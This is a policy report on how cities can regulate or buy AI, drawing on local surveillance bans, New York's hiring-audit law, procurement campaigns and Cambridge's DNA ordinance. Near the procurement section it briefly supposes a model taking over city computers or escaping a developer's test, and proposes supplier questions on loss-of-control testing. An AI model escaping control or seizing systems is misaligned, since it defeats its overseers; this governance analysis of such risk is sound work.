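A licence-plate reader photographs passing cars and records the plate, the time and the place. One camera reveals little about a driver, but a network that many police forces share can reveal where someone lives, works and worships. In 2025 and 2026, much of the opposition came from people who feared federal immigration officers would use these networks to find immigrants.

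Bloomington had more than 40 cameras from the company Flock Safety under a contract it signed in December 2024. On January 30, 2026, about 700 people gathered outside city hall to demand that the city cancel its Flock contracts. In March the council unanimously asked for a report on who could see the data and announced that it would write an ordinance on surveillance technology, according to the Indiana Daily Student's *Bloomington City Council passes Flock limits resolution, delays considering housing ordinance* (2026). The contract expired the next day, but Mayor Kerry Thomson did not tell the public until mid-April that the city had let it lapse.

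The council voted 7–0 on October 14 to stop city agencies from acquiring, operating or accessing plate readers. Askins reports that the ban has several parts that address problems other cities had:

- City agencies may not search, request or obtain plate data that other agencies or private companies collect, which rules out the kind of request that Austin's police made to Leander.
- They may not use certain camera systems that detect, recognise or track automatically if outsiders can independently get at the recordings.
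- They may keep conventional security cameras, but the city must publish rules on who can see the recordings and how long it stores them.
- They need a further ordinance from the council before they use any permitted camera for facial recognition or to track people automatically.

The main dispute was over an amendment that allows access to recordings for criminal investigations. It passed 5–2, although opponents worried that it could weaken the ban. Their concern was reasonable, because police want recordings mainly for criminal investigations. The exception's effect will depend on how often officers use it and whether the council finds out.

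The ban was less than two months old in early December, so it is too early to say whether it will last. It may have been easier to pass because the city had managed without its Flock contract for seven months. The ban will be harder to defend if police say that plate data from another town would have helped them find a missing child or a murder suspect. According to American Community Media's *Sanctuary or Surveillance?*, even Berkeley and San Francisco, which are known for protecting privacy, planned to reconsider votes on expanding license plate cameras.

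### New York City's rule on hiring software

The surveillance bans mostly restrict what a city's own employees do. New York City's Local Law 144 is closer to Bloomington's superintelligence ban because it regulates how private companies use AI. The council passed it in late 2021, and after two delays the city began enforcing it on July 5, 2023. It was the first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

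The law applies to software that scores or ranks people for hiring or promotion. An employer that uses such a tool must:

1. have an independent auditor test it every year for differences between sexes and between racial or ethnic groups;
2. publish a summary of the results;
3. tell candidates that it uses the tool.

Auditors measure bias with an impact ratio, which compares the rates at which a tool selects different groups. If a tool advances 50% of men and 35% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.7. Federal regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to look more closely. Local Law 144, the city's law, sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool without violating it.

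In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues report that 155 Cornell University students searched the websites and job pages of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to candidates in October and November 2023. The students spent up to half an hour on each employer, much as a determined applicant might. With some help from the employers, the researchers confirmed 18 reports and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, they found 14 reports and 12 notices.

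The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two companies could use the same software and only one would need an audit, depending on how their managers say they use the score. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, has decided that the law doesn't apply, or is ignoring it. The researchers call this uncertainty "null compliance". Of 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

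The published audits looked suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. In a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market did worse, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Employers have a financial reason to withhold bad results. The maximum fine for one continuing violation is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while publishing bad results could help someone bring a discrimination case that would cost the employer much more.

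One employer said it used automated tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City in order to comply. That is a success for New York applicants who distrust such software, but the company did not have to improve the tools it still used on applicants in other cities.

The city's enforcement was also weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller, which covered the first two years of enforcement. The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential problems. The city's helpline misdirected 75% of the staff's test calls, so those complaints never reached the department. The department also hadn't consulted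 the city's technology office before deciding whether companies had complied.

The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, so enforcement may improve. But even with better staff, the law would still put duties only on employers, most of whom rent their tools from software companies, many of them outside the city. *Null Compliance* points out that neither the employer nor its auditor typically has access to the developer's training data. A city rule on frontier models would have the same problem, with far more complicated systems.

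### A clear object, an actor the city controls and someone to check

Three conditions explain much of the difference between these measures. People must be able to recognise what the rule restricts, the city must have authority over whoever might break it, and someone must have the access and skill to check compliance. The table applies these conditions to the main cases.

| Measure | Clear object | Actor the city controls | Someone able to check | Result |
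|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking limits in restaurants | Yes | Yes, restaurants in the city | Yes, any customer | Thousands of local smoking rules; 32 states acted by 2000 |
| Facial recognition bans | Yes | City police, but not other forces or private networks | Rarely; reporters found most breaches | Two major bans loosened; police got around others |
| Bloomington's plate-reader ban | Yes | Yes, city agencies | Easy for cameras, harder for data requests | Too new to judge |
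| Local Law 144 | No; it depends on how the employer uses a score | Employers, but not most developers | Poorly so far | In force, with few published audits |
| Bloomington's superintelligence ban | No | Few, if any, developers | No | Vetoed |

The conditions are a better guide to whether people will obey a ban than to whether it will remain popular. New Orleans could have changed its rules during a crime wave even if enforcement had been perfect. San Francisco's voters changed their city's rules even though its police had apparently gained little from the searches they arranged elsewhere.

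A superintelligence ban would meet the first condition even less well than Local Law 144 does, because Bloomington would have to rely on the developer's own account of its system. If the city found no violations in five years, nobody would know whether the ban had worked, superintelligence did not exist, or someone was running it unnoticed.

On the second condition, Bloomington could bind its own departments but not a developer in California. It could also bind local businesses, much as New York bound employers, though with more legal risk.

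New York City's inspectors checked documents that companies had posted online and missed most of the potential problems, even though the city has more than eight million people and a technology office. Bloomington is far smaller and would have to examine the system itself rather than posted documents. It could hire an outside laboratory, but the laboratory would need the developer's cooperation.

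A superintelligence ban could also become harder to keep after it passed. Bloomington's council could vote for its ban without taking a useful product away from anyone, because none existed. Facial recognition was already useful to the police when cities banned it, and the exceptions came when officials thought they needed it. If a superintelligent system ever went on sale, hospitals and businesses would probably ask for exceptions at once, and a council that refused would deny its residents benefits that people in the next town could have.

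A narrower ordinance could meet all three conditions. The council could bar city departments from letting any AI system change the water plant's settings or dispatch an ambulance without a named employee's approval. Staff would know what the rule covered, the city would have authority over them, and an auditor could compare the system's log with the approvals. The rule could prevent some accidents in Bloomington, but it would not stop a company elsewhere from building a superintelligent system.

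## Does city purchasing change what suppliers do?

A council can tell its own staff how to use an AI system, but to change the system itself, the city needs its supplier to cooperate. It can try to bring this about in three ways:

- It can write a requirement into the contract, so that the supplier must meet it to get paid.
- It can agree on a shared standard with other cities. Each city then has less drafting to do, and the supplier can give every customer the same answer.
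- It can refuse to buy from a company until the company changes something, which may have nothing to do with the product.

The best evidence on shared standards comes from green buildings, and the best on excluding suppliers comes from the campaign against apartheid. There is less evidence on AI contracts because most of the cities' terms are only a few years old.

### Green buildings in California

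In the 2000s, some Californian cities began requiring their own new buildings to meet LEED, a private points-based standard for environmental design. The rules did not apply to private developers. Simcoe and Toffel (2014), in *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, examined whether private developers adopted the standard anyway.

Cities with such rules were larger, richer and greener than other cities, so Simcoe and Toffel compared 26 of them with 180 cities that had no rule but were similar in population and in the share of cars that were Toyota Priuses. They used the Prius share as a rough sign of how much residents cared about the environment. Developers in the 26 cities registered about two more private LEED projects a year than developers in the matched cities, or roughly 30% more. Cities that had no rule but bordered a city with one had 12% more registrations than their own matches.

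A city with a green-building rule might also give green projects faster permits, which would raise private registrations regardless of what the city buys. Neighbouring towns have no such rule to promote, so faster permits are a less likely explanation for the result there.

Simcoe and Toffel think the rules probably solved a coordination problem. An architect has little reason to train in LEED until clients ask for it, and a developer has little reason to ask while few local architects know it. Municipal projects gave architects and contractors a reliable source of work. More of them earned the LEED qualification in cities with a rule and could then offer those skills to private clients nearby.

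When Simcoe and Toffel followed each city over time, the increase among neighbours remained statistically significant, but the increase in the 26 cities did not. The 30% figure for the cities is therefore less certain than the 12% figure for their neighbours, especially since a similar comparison over time removed the apparent benefits of climate plans in Millard-Ball's research. Simcoe and Toffel also did not measure whether the new buildings used less energy.

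Simcoe and Toffel caution against applying their result where government buys only a small share of the product, where buyers gain little directly, or where the standard is already mature. Government accounts for about a quarter of American spending on maintenance and repair construction, but probably a far smaller share of spending on frontier AI. But standards for auditing AI models are still young, so a requirement shared by many cities could influence which one the market settles on. The market could also settle on a weak standard. Simcoe and Toffel note that firms sometimes write voluntary standards to head off stricter regulation, and that suppliers that would otherwise have done better may aim just above a fixed pass mark.

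### Refusing to buy: South Africa

American campaigners against apartheid, South Africa's system of racial segregation and white minority rule, asked governments and universities to sell their shares in companies that operated in the country (divestment) and to stop buying from those companies (selective purchasing). By the end of 1989, 26 states, 22 counties and more than 90 cities had taken some form of binding economic action, according to Richard Knight's *Sanctions, Disinvestment, and U.S. Corporations in South Africa* (1990).

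About 200 companies left South Africa between 1985 and 1990. General Motors and IBM announced their departures within two days of each other in October 1986. Kodak left and stopped supplying its products to the country, but General Motors sold its factory to local managers, who kept making its cars under licence, and the new owners of IBM's subsidiary kept selling IBM computers. Some cities responded by extending their rules to cover licences and distribution deals as well as factories.

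It is hard to say how many companies left South Africa because of city contracts, since they also had commercial reasons to go. The country declared a state of emergency in 1985, Chase Manhattan stopped renewing loans to borrowers there that summer, and the currency fell sharply. Mobil, one of the largest American investors, stayed until 1989 and blamed a change in federal tax law when it left. The clearest example of a purchasing rule driving out a company is Apple's departure from Burma in 1996, when Apple cited the Massachusetts law that the Supreme Court later struck down in *Crosby*.

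Local governments also acted before Congress did. Berkeley's voters chose divestment in 1979, and dozens of other local governments had acted by October 1986, when Congress passed the Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act over President Ronald Reagan's veto. The act banned new American investment in South Africa and imports of its coal, steel and uranium, among other goods. The local laws gave members of Congress evidence that their voters supported sanctions, but members had also seen television reports of police violence and almost two years of protests outside the South African embassy in Washington. The divestment campaign is probably a better precedent for the persuasion view than the nuclear-free zones, though the effect of the local laws is no easier to isolate.

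Congress left it unclear whether the bill would displace the local laws. Senator Richard Lugar, who managed the bill, said it would, and members of the House said it would not. Most cities kept their rules, and in 1989 Maryland's highest court upheld Baltimore's divestment of its pension funds.

Economists have found little sign that the boycott of South Africa hurt companies' share prices. Siew Hong Teoh, Ivo Welch and Paul Wazzan (1999), in *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets*, found that pension-fund divestment, sanctions laws and company withdrawals had no discernible effect on the value of companies with South African operations. They concluded that investors saw the boycott as a "sideshow". For companies that announced they were leaving, Meznar, Nigh and Kwok (1994), in *Effect of Announcements of Withdrawal from South Africa on Stockholder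 Wealth*, found that share prices fell, while Posnikoff (1997), in *Disinvestment from South Africa*, found that they rose.

These studies are better evidence about divestment than about purchasing. A company loses income when a city cancels a contract, but not when a pension fund sells its shares. That loss may lead the company's managers to decide that a foreign subsidiary is not worth keeping.

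That calculation worked against South Africa partly because the country was a small market for most American companies. A city that refused to buy from anyone who trains frontier models would be asking a developer to give up its main business to keep a minor customer. The developer would give up much less if the city asked it only to publish test results or let an outsider check them.

The anti-apartheid campaign also had a milder option of this kind. In 1977 Leon Sullivan, a Baptist minister on General Motors' board, wrote a code of conduct that called for equal pay and desegregated workplaces in South Africa. An outside firm graded the companies that signed, and some governments exempted those with good grades from their restrictions. Sullivan gave up on the code in 1987 and called for companies to leave South Africa, because apartheid was still in place after ten years. Working conditions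 had improved at the companies that signed, but good grades had also given companies a reason to stay in the country.

### The GovAI Coalition

San José found in 2023 that one city has little leverage over AI suppliers. When its staff asked companies about privacy and data use, the companies were hesitant to answer, according to the GovAI Coalition's *Government AI Coalition* page. Staff elsewhere had the same trouble, and that November about 50 agencies met to found the GovAI Coalition. By April 2026 it had more than 3,000 members from over 900 agencies, according to Government Technology's *San Jose City Council Makes GovAI Coalition a Nonprofit*. San José's council voted that month to make it an independent non-profit.

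The GovAI Coalition's main tools for buyers are a form, the *FactSheet for AI Systems*, and a contract addendum, the Vendor Agreement. Suppliers fill in the FactSheet with details of their system's training data, test data, performance, bias, typical errors and data protection. The Vendor Agreement has ten provisions, covering areas including performance, bias, human oversight, incident response and auditing. A city's lawyers can attach it to a purchase, which makes it binding on the supplier. According to the coalition's *A Guide to Our Deliverables* (2024), if buyers standardise what they expect, companies can build one product that satisfies hundreds of agencies.

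Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing*, examined 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed 19 people who sell AI to governments or work in public agencies. Suppliers usually explained well what their product was for. They said much less about how well it worked:

- 21 of the 39 gave no performance results, and 18 of those 21 named a measure of performance without giving a number.
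- 22 received the lowest score for describing their training data. One said only that the company had collected it with "proprietary methods".
- None of the reported evaluations used a public dataset, so a buyer could not repeat the test or compare two products on it.

Suppliers gave vague answers for several reasons. The coalition publishes many of the forms in a searchable registry, so some companies treated theirs as an advertisement. Others worried that competitors would learn their methods through public-records requests. Many did not know the answers because they had built their product on another company's model and had no access to its training data. Pressure from buyers cannot fix that unless it also reaches the company that made the model.

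Kuehnert and colleagues still found the form useful for starting conversations. One agency employee said a supplier gave an imperfect answer because it trusted the agency not to use the answer against it, and the two then worked on improving the system. This is some evidence that asking can change a product, but it is a single anecdote, and the researchers advise the coalition not to certify products based on FactSheets alone.

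Coalition members also don't have to refuse a supplier that leaves half the form blank. The coalition could make refusal easier through joint contracts. In February 2025, it launched an online hub to help agencies buy AI (Andrews, 2025, *GovAI Coalition and Pavilion introduce AI contract hub*). If the contracts there included stronger terms, a small town could use them without negotiating.

### From Amsterdam to the EU's model clauses

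In 2018, Amsterdam developed standard contract clauses for buying software that makes or supports decisions. They require the supplier to explain how a system reaches its results and to give the city enough technical information to check it. The Procurement of AI Community's *Draft EU Clauses* (2023) are based on Amsterdam's text. According to Living-in.EU's *Standard EU model contractual AI clauses*, legal experts drafted the EU clauses, and a network of European cities and regions reviewed them with the European Commission's department for the internal market.

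Amsterdam's contract became the basis of a template for public buyers across the EU, without a court case or a new law. But using the template is voluntary, and the lawyers rewrote the clauses to fit the EU's AI Act, so much of the substance now comes from that law. The template's spread also doesn't show that suppliers changed their products.

The EU's model clauses come in a full version for "high-risk" systems and a lighter one for others. Both cover risk management, including testing and continuous monitoring, according to IAPP's *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement*. But the 2023 lighter version had no default terms on audits or corrective action. Sanchez-Graells, in *Final EU model contractual AI Clauses available*, warned that a buyer who started from it might ask for too little.

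"High-risk" here refers to the risk that a particular use of AI, such as ranking job applicants, poses to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The AI Act deals separately with the danger that the underlying model could help someone make a pathogen, through its rules for developers of the largest models.

### Does any city ask about frontier risk?

Austin and Berkeley have written more recent policies. Austin City Council's *Resolution No. 20250424-055* (2025) directs the city manager to set up risk assessments, annual public audits and human review for all AI the city uses. Staff must suspend any tool found to be discriminatory until it is fixed. Much of the text protects city employees, and the city must consult their union before an AI system eliminates or significantly alters jobs.

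*The Berkeley Rule* (Bartlett and Tregub, 2026) put ten principles before Berkeley's council in March 2026. Most of the document is advisory, and a council committee had asked for parts of it to be less prescriptive. It suggests a checklist for suppliers, common security certifications, and contract terms that set deadlines for fixing problems after an audit or an accident. It comes closer to frontier risk than the other documents because its section on alignment gives the example of someone asking a chatbot how to build a weapon. But the purchasing standards that follow include no question for suppliers about whether anyone has tested for that.

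| Document | Bias, privacy or transparency | Incidents | Developer's plan for catastrophic risk | Tests for dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI FactSheet | Yes | Asks how an agency can report problems | No, but has a box for a link to the supplier's "responsible AI strategy" | No |
| GovAI Vendor Agreement | Yes | Yes, for the product the city buys | No | No |
| EU model clauses, high-risk version | Yes | Corrective action by the supplier | No | No |
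| Austin's resolution | Yes | Suspension of biased tools | No | No |
| Berkeley Rule | Yes | A public log and deadlines for repairs | No | No |

The gap is understandable, because a city that buys a permit chatbot is much more likely to suffer from wrong answers or a data leak than from a bioweapon, and its staff know how to look for those problems. Still, these documents provide no evidence that city purchasing already reduces frontier AI risk, with the partial exception of incident response. The GovAI Coalition's template response plan defines an AI incident broadly enough to include any harm or near miss to people or property. It would cover a model that took over a city's computers, but not the same model escaping from a test at its developer's laboratory.

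### How much is a city's business worth?

A supplier's willingness to accept new terms depends partly on how much money it would lose by refusing. Anthropic said in April 2026 that its revenue was running at more than $30 billion a year. The figure has probably risen since, which would make the shares in the table smaller. San José had bought 89 ChatGPT accounts by July 2025 at about $400 each, the Associated Press reported. The city has about 7,000 employees. American local governments employ roughly 14 million people, more than half of them in education.

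| Buyer | Assumption | Yearly spending | Share of $30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| San José in 2025 | 89 accounts at $400 | $35,600 | 0.0001% |
| San José, generous estimate | An account for every employee, and as much again for AI inside other software | $5.6 million | 0.02% |
| All US local governments at San José's 2025 rate | 178,000 accounts at $400 | $71 million | 0.2% |
| All US local governments, generous estimate | Accounts for a quarter of employees, and as much again for AI inside other software | $2.8 billion | 9% |

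The 9% figure is based on one developer getting all the money. If three developers shared it equally, each would get about 3% of $30 billion. Even that is too high, because the companies that sell permit software or camera systems keep much of what cities pay them instead of passing it on to the model's developer.

The own-powers view is right that cities have more influence together, since a frontier developer would hardly notice losing San José as a customer but would notice losing every local government in the country. However, the cities would all have to insist on the same terms, which the coalition's rules don't require.

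A buyer's size does not guarantee success either. In early 2026 the US Defense Department demanded that Anthropic drop its limits on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, although its contract was worth up to $200 million, and the Trump administration told federal agencies to stop using its products. Anthropic gave up far more than any city could offer rather than accept a term it strongly opposed. A developer might be readier to agree with a city, though, because a city would want more safeguards, not fewer.

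A supplier is more likely to agree to a small customer's request if meeting it costs little. Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses* similarly warns buyers that unrealistic demands can prolong negotiations or cause them to fail.

### Three questions a supplier could answer now

A city can ask about frontier risk without asking anyone to do new research, because SB 53 already makes large developers publish risk plans and model reports. It could add three questions to its contracts:

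1. Which AI model does the product use, who developed it, and where has the developer published its plan for managing catastrophic risk?
2. What does the developer's published report on that model say about tests for help with weapons, for cyberattacks and for loss of human control, and did anyone outside the company take part in them?
3. What does the published plan say the developer will do after a serious safety incident, and which incidents involving this model has it disclosed to the public?

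A small company that sells a permit chatbot built on a frontier model cannot describe the model's training data, but it can name the model and find the developer's documents in an afternoon. The FactSheet does not currently require the name. It asks for a "general description" of the model, and a supplier could answer "large language model." Some of the people Kuehnert and colleagues interviewed suggested standard entries for widely used models. The coalition could prepare one entry for each model, and hundreds of suppliers could refer to it.

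The questions concern the product the city is buying, so they also fit within the freedom that courts give a government acting as a customer. A city could reasonably require the supplier to answer them again whenever it switches models. The city might also want the supplier to pass on warnings from the developer, though suppliers may resist because this goes beyond what is already public.

Some suppliers would have to reply that the developer has published no plan or tests. This could happen with a model from a small laboratory, or from a foreign company that has not complied with California's law. The city might still accept such a model for summarising meetings but demand an independent test before letting it help dispatch ambulances.

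The answers alone would not make any model safer. Developers write the plans and reports, and a city that only files the links would repeat the mistake of treating a completed form as an evaluation. Somebody has to read the documents and notice when a developer drops a test it used to run. Few cities can afford to employ a reviewer for this, but 900 agencies could share one.

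## Can a city change what its universities do?

The clearest case of a city changing university research comes from Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard University and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In 1977 its council restricted experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. Both universities obeyed, and some of their biologists had to work elsewhere for a while. Few cities could do the same with AI, because many universities belong to a state and because companies, not universities, train the largest models.

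### The hearings and the citizens' board

In 1975 biologists met at Asilomar, California, to discuss whether recombinant DNA could create dangerous organisms. Most of them wanted the research to continue with precautions. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of biomedical research, issued guidelines based largely on their discussions. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from P1 to P4, the strictest. They also called for researchers to use weakened bacteria that would be unlikely to spread to people.

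Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory and had announced a public meeting about it that February in a local newspaper's classified advertisements. The notice did not mention recombinant DNA, and few people came. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) describes how the dispute became public anyway. Several Harvard biologists opposed the laboratory, and worried scientists invited a city councillor to watch the university's internal review. In June a Boston weekly ran a cover story, "Biohazards at Harvard", which reached the mayor, Alfred Vellucci. He already enjoyed confronting Harvard and had once proposed paving Harvard Yard for parking.

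The council held hearings on June 23 and July 7, 1976. At the second, it voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, an account by a left-wing scientists' group whose members had helped to start the debate. (Scheffler describes the moratorium as covering all recombinant DNA work.)

The city manager, James Sullivan, then had to appoint a review board. He chose about eight residents, including a nun who worked for a Catholic hospital, a structural engineer, a doctor and a former mayor. In his letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976), Sullivan explained that he had rejected a mix of supporters, opponents and neutral members because the two sides would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. He had also rejected a panel of experts because the experts were the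 people who disagreed.

The board met twice a week for four months and ran its sessions like a jury trial, according to Cambridge Day (2026), a local news site. It could hire consultants and ask both universities for reports and laboratory plans. In December it unanimously recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines and some extra conditions. Vellucci wanted to extend the ban another 90 days, but the council agreed to only 30, according to Dalton's *DNA, Eventually* in Harvard's student newspaper.

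In its report, the board said its broad membership had kept the discussion free of worry that the universities might lose money or researchers. In Bloomington in 2023, by contrast, a brief message about research funding helped stop a resolution from passing.

### The 1977 ordinance

The council adopted the board's recommendations 9–0 on February 7, 1977. Until then, NIH could enforce its guidelines only on laboratories that it funded. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made them binding on everyone in the city and added several requirements:

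- Each institution had to write a safety manual and train its laboratory staff.
- Each institution's biohazards committee had to include an outside resident whom the city approved.
- Every P3 experiment had to use weakened organisms that NIH had certified.
- Institutions had to check, as far as they could, whether the organisms survived in laboratory workers' bodies.
- Nobody could do experiments that needed P4 containment.

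A new city committee reviewed proposals and visited laboratories. The health commissioner could close a laboratory that broke the rules, which would have deterred Harvard much more than the fine of $200 a day.

The Cambridge ordinance bound the universities, but it also moved some of their research elsewhere. David Baltimore, a Nobel prizewinner at MIT, complained to the university's provost that he wanted to do research that was "legal by NIH" standards but not in Cambridge. Until Harvard finished its own P3 laboratory, its biologists had to borrow space at MIT, in New York State or further away. Walter Gilbert, a Harvard chemist who feared that the local rules would delay him, did important gene-cloning experiments at a British biological warfare laboratory.

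Harvard pressed Congress for federal standards largely because of its friction with the city, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA*. Congress never passed such a law, so Cambridge kept its own rules.

It is much harder to say whether the rules made anyone safer. Cambridge Day reports that recombinant DNA research has caused no known public health crisis, in Cambridge or anywhere else. The NIH guidelines alone may have been enough to prevent one, or the danger may have been small from the start.

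### Why biotechnology companies came anyway

Cambridge and its neighbours now have the world's densest cluster of biotechnology companies, and about 130 companies hold city permits for biological research. The city's rules evidently did not drive the industry away. Feldman and Lowe (2008) argue in *Consensus from Controversy* that the ordinance helped anchor the industry there.

Biogen, the first such company to choose Cambridge, looked at nearby cities in 1980. An executive wrote that Cambridge was preferable because "the battle […] has been fought", while other places were still uncertain. The city had accidentally repealed its rules in 1978, and the mistake came to light when Biogen sent a letter of inquiry. The company then helped negotiate a new version, which the council passed 8–1 in 1981. Biogen accepted inspections and fees but not a full annual public review of its permit, because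 it was about to spend millions of dollars on a building.

The Genetics Institute, another start-up, tried to avoid regulation and fared worse. It proposed a laboratory in neighbouring Somerville, which had no rules, but about 200 residents came to a meeting about the plan in 1981, and the city would not grant a permit. The company opened in Boston after a similar fight there, then moved to Cambridge in 1982. Banks later asked the Cambridge committee for proof that a company had passed the city's review before lending to it.

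But both companies also wanted to be close to Harvard and MIT, where their founders worked. Scheffler notes that companies in California often chose towns with lenient rules. Stable regulation probably helped Cambridge keep companies that already had a strong reason to be there. This offers some reassurance to a council whose mayor fears losing investors, but few cities have a university like Harvard.

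Eight other cities and two states followed with their own laws on DNA research, according to Cambridge Day, and by 2024 about 90 communities in the Boston area had local rules. From the 1990s the industry's trade group promoted a model based on the Cambridge ordinance, because it wanted towns to settle their rules before a company arrived.

### Why Harvard and MIT had to obey

Harvard and MIT are private, so they had no general exemption from city law. They also needed the city's cooperation to build a laboratory, connect it to the sewers and protect it from fire. Massachusetts gives its cities broad powers over public health, and in the 1980s the state's highest court confirmed that Cambridge could use those powers to restrict research. In that case Arthur D. Little, a consulting firm, challenged a ban on the toxic chemicals it was testing for the Defense Department.

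The existing federal guidelines mattered just as much. NIH's scientists had already graded the dangers and matched precautions to experiments, so the citizens' board could start from their work and add conditions where it thought they had been too lenient. The City of Cambridge's current rules, *Recombinant DNA Technology* (2022), would keep the last federal version in force there if NIH abolished its guidelines.

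A council could use the same approach for AI if a federal agency published graded precautions for AI experiments, but nothing comparable to the NIH guidelines exists yet. Inspection would also be difficult because Harvard and MIT share a large computing centre in Holyoke, about 90 miles west of Cambridge. An inspector who visited their AI laboratories would see little of the equipment.

### Cambridge votes on nuclear weapons research

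On November 8, 1983, six years after the DNA ordinance, 60% of Cambridge voters rejected a much stricter measure, a ban on nuclear weapons work in the city. The ban would have made it a crime to research, develop or produce the weapons or their components, after giving employers two years to switch to other work. It exempted basic research that did not have weapons as its main purpose.

The main target was Draper Laboratory, which designed guidance systems for the Trident II and MX missiles. Draper had belonged to MIT until 1973, when the university separated from it after student protests against military research. The protests changed what MIT did, but the weapons work continued nearby.

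In early summer, pollsters working for Draper found that voters favoured the ban two to one, according to a January 1984 report in *Physics Today*. Draper then organised Citizens Against Research Bans, which hired consultants and recruited professors from Harvard and MIT. Its chairman, the Harvard historian Ernest May, argued that the measure would outlaw even some teaching about arms control. Supporters denied this, pointing to the ban's exemption for basic research.

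The opponents raised $540,000, half of it from outside Massachusetts, while supporters raised about $35,000 (Gomez 1983, *Corporations Helped Halt Nuclear Free Cambridge*). Military contractors such as General Dynamics and Rockwell contributed, partly because other cities were considering similar laws. Supporters calculated that the opponents, who won, had spent $17.50 for each of the 29,000 people who voted.

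Draper's employees could not have decided the result by themselves, because only 180 of its 1,800 staff lived in Cambridge and the weapons ban lost by nearly 6,000 votes. The campaign spending probably changed some minds, but the ban was also harder to support than the 1977 DNA ordinance, which let nearly all the research continue under conditions. The ban would have ended work that already brought Draper about $120 million a year in defence contracts. A city that tried to ban AI research at a university with large industry contracts should expect a similar campaign, funded by much richer donors.

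### State universities and the University of California

Most large public universities are arms of their state, and a city generally cannot regulate the state that created it. The University of California is especially well protected because the state constitution gives the regents, who govern the university, "full powers of organization and government". In 1978 a California appeals court held that Santa Monica could not apply its building rules to facilities the university built for educational purposes.

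The National Library of Medicine lists Berkeley among the cities that tried to regulate university research on recombinant DNA after the Asilomar conference. Cetus, a private biotechnology company in Berkeley, expected regulation and put its DNA laboratories in neighbouring Emeryville. The university was unlikely to move, but it had a strong claim to be exempt. When Berkeley's voters made their city nuclear-free in 1986, the University of California was running the nation's two nuclear weapons design laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore, and it continued to run both for about twenty years.

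The exemption has limits. In 2019 California's supreme court let San Francisco make state universities collect a city tax from drivers who park on campus, because the drivers owed the tax. Cities can also use state laws that bind the university. Berkeley sued over the environmental effects of the campus's growth, and in 2021 the university agreed to pay the city about $83 million over 16 years. But state legislators can change those laws, as they did within weeks of the university failing in court to lift an enrolment freeze that a residents' group had won under the same environmental law.

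### Ypsilanti and the Los Alamos computing centre

The University of Michigan and Los Alamos National Laboratory plan to build a $1.25 billion computing centre in Ypsilanti Township, a few miles from the university's main campus in Ann Arbor. According to the university, the centre would have a 240,000-square-foot federal building, partly for classified research, and an academic building of about 50,000 square feet. It would start at 50 megawatts of power and could grow to 100. Los Alamos has confirmed that it would use its part for nuclear weapons research, among other things.

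Two local governments oppose the project, and their demands have changed over time:

- In August 2025, Ypsilanti Township asked the university to move the centre from Textile Road, near the Huron River, to a former General Motors site at Willow Run.
- In October 2025, the separate City of Ypsilanti called for a "complete and permanent cessation" of the project, according to 404 Media's *A Small Town Is Fighting a $1.2 Billion AI Datacenter*. The city also decided to join Mayors for Peace.
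- On March 31, 2026, the township dropped its support for Willow Run and opposed a Los Alamos facility anywhere within its borders, according to The Sun Times News (2026).

The city had no authority over the site, which is outside its limits. The township would normally control building there, but it acknowledges on its *Data Center Information* page that the university is exempt from its zoning and pays it no property tax. The township therefore turned to the services the centre needs. At its request, the local utilities authority voted in April 2026 to refuse water and sewer service to data centres for 12 months. The university called this "unlawfully discriminatory" and threatened legal action, according to 404 Media's *University Claims Withholding Water From Nuclear Weapons Data Center Is 'Unlawfully Discriminatory'*. On August 18 the township board also froze major electrical construction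 for 180 days, which could affect the substation that DTE, a private power company, would need to supply the centre.

Neither measure lasts long enough to stop the project. The electrical freeze ends in February 2027 and the water moratorium in April, but the university doesn't expect to start building until late 2027. To stop it, the township and the utility would have to extend the measures and probably defend them in court.

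On November 19, 2026, the university's regents voted 7–1 to approve $785 million in construction costs. The dissenter, Paul Brown, objected that the university had not properly consulted residents. The regents also committed $5 million over five years to the surrounding area, but this did little to reduce opposition. Township officials promised to use every legal means to stop the centre (Allnutt 2026, *‘We don't want your community benefits’*).

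The township's attorney, Douglas Winters, argues that the university has gone beyond the autonomy that Michigan's constitution gives it. More than four-fifths of the planned floor space is for the federal building, so a judge might doubt that a university's exemption should cover a building mainly for someone else's classified work. But the university can reply that it has collaborated with Los Alamos for decades and that research is part of its purpose. If Los Alamos built the centre itself, it could claim the federal government's immunity from local law.

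Democrats in the Michigan House introduced a bill in June to end the university's exemption from local land-use rules. The regents might challenge such a law under the state constitution. Voters across Michigan elect the regents, so opponents could also try to vote them out, though only a small share of those voters live in the township.

Funding may be a bigger obstacle than the township. The university says Los Alamos will contribute $300 million, but a Los Alamos spokesperson said the classified centre was not in the federal nuclear agency's budget plans for future years (Giella, 2026, *Michigan community vows to fight back against billion dollar "data center"*).

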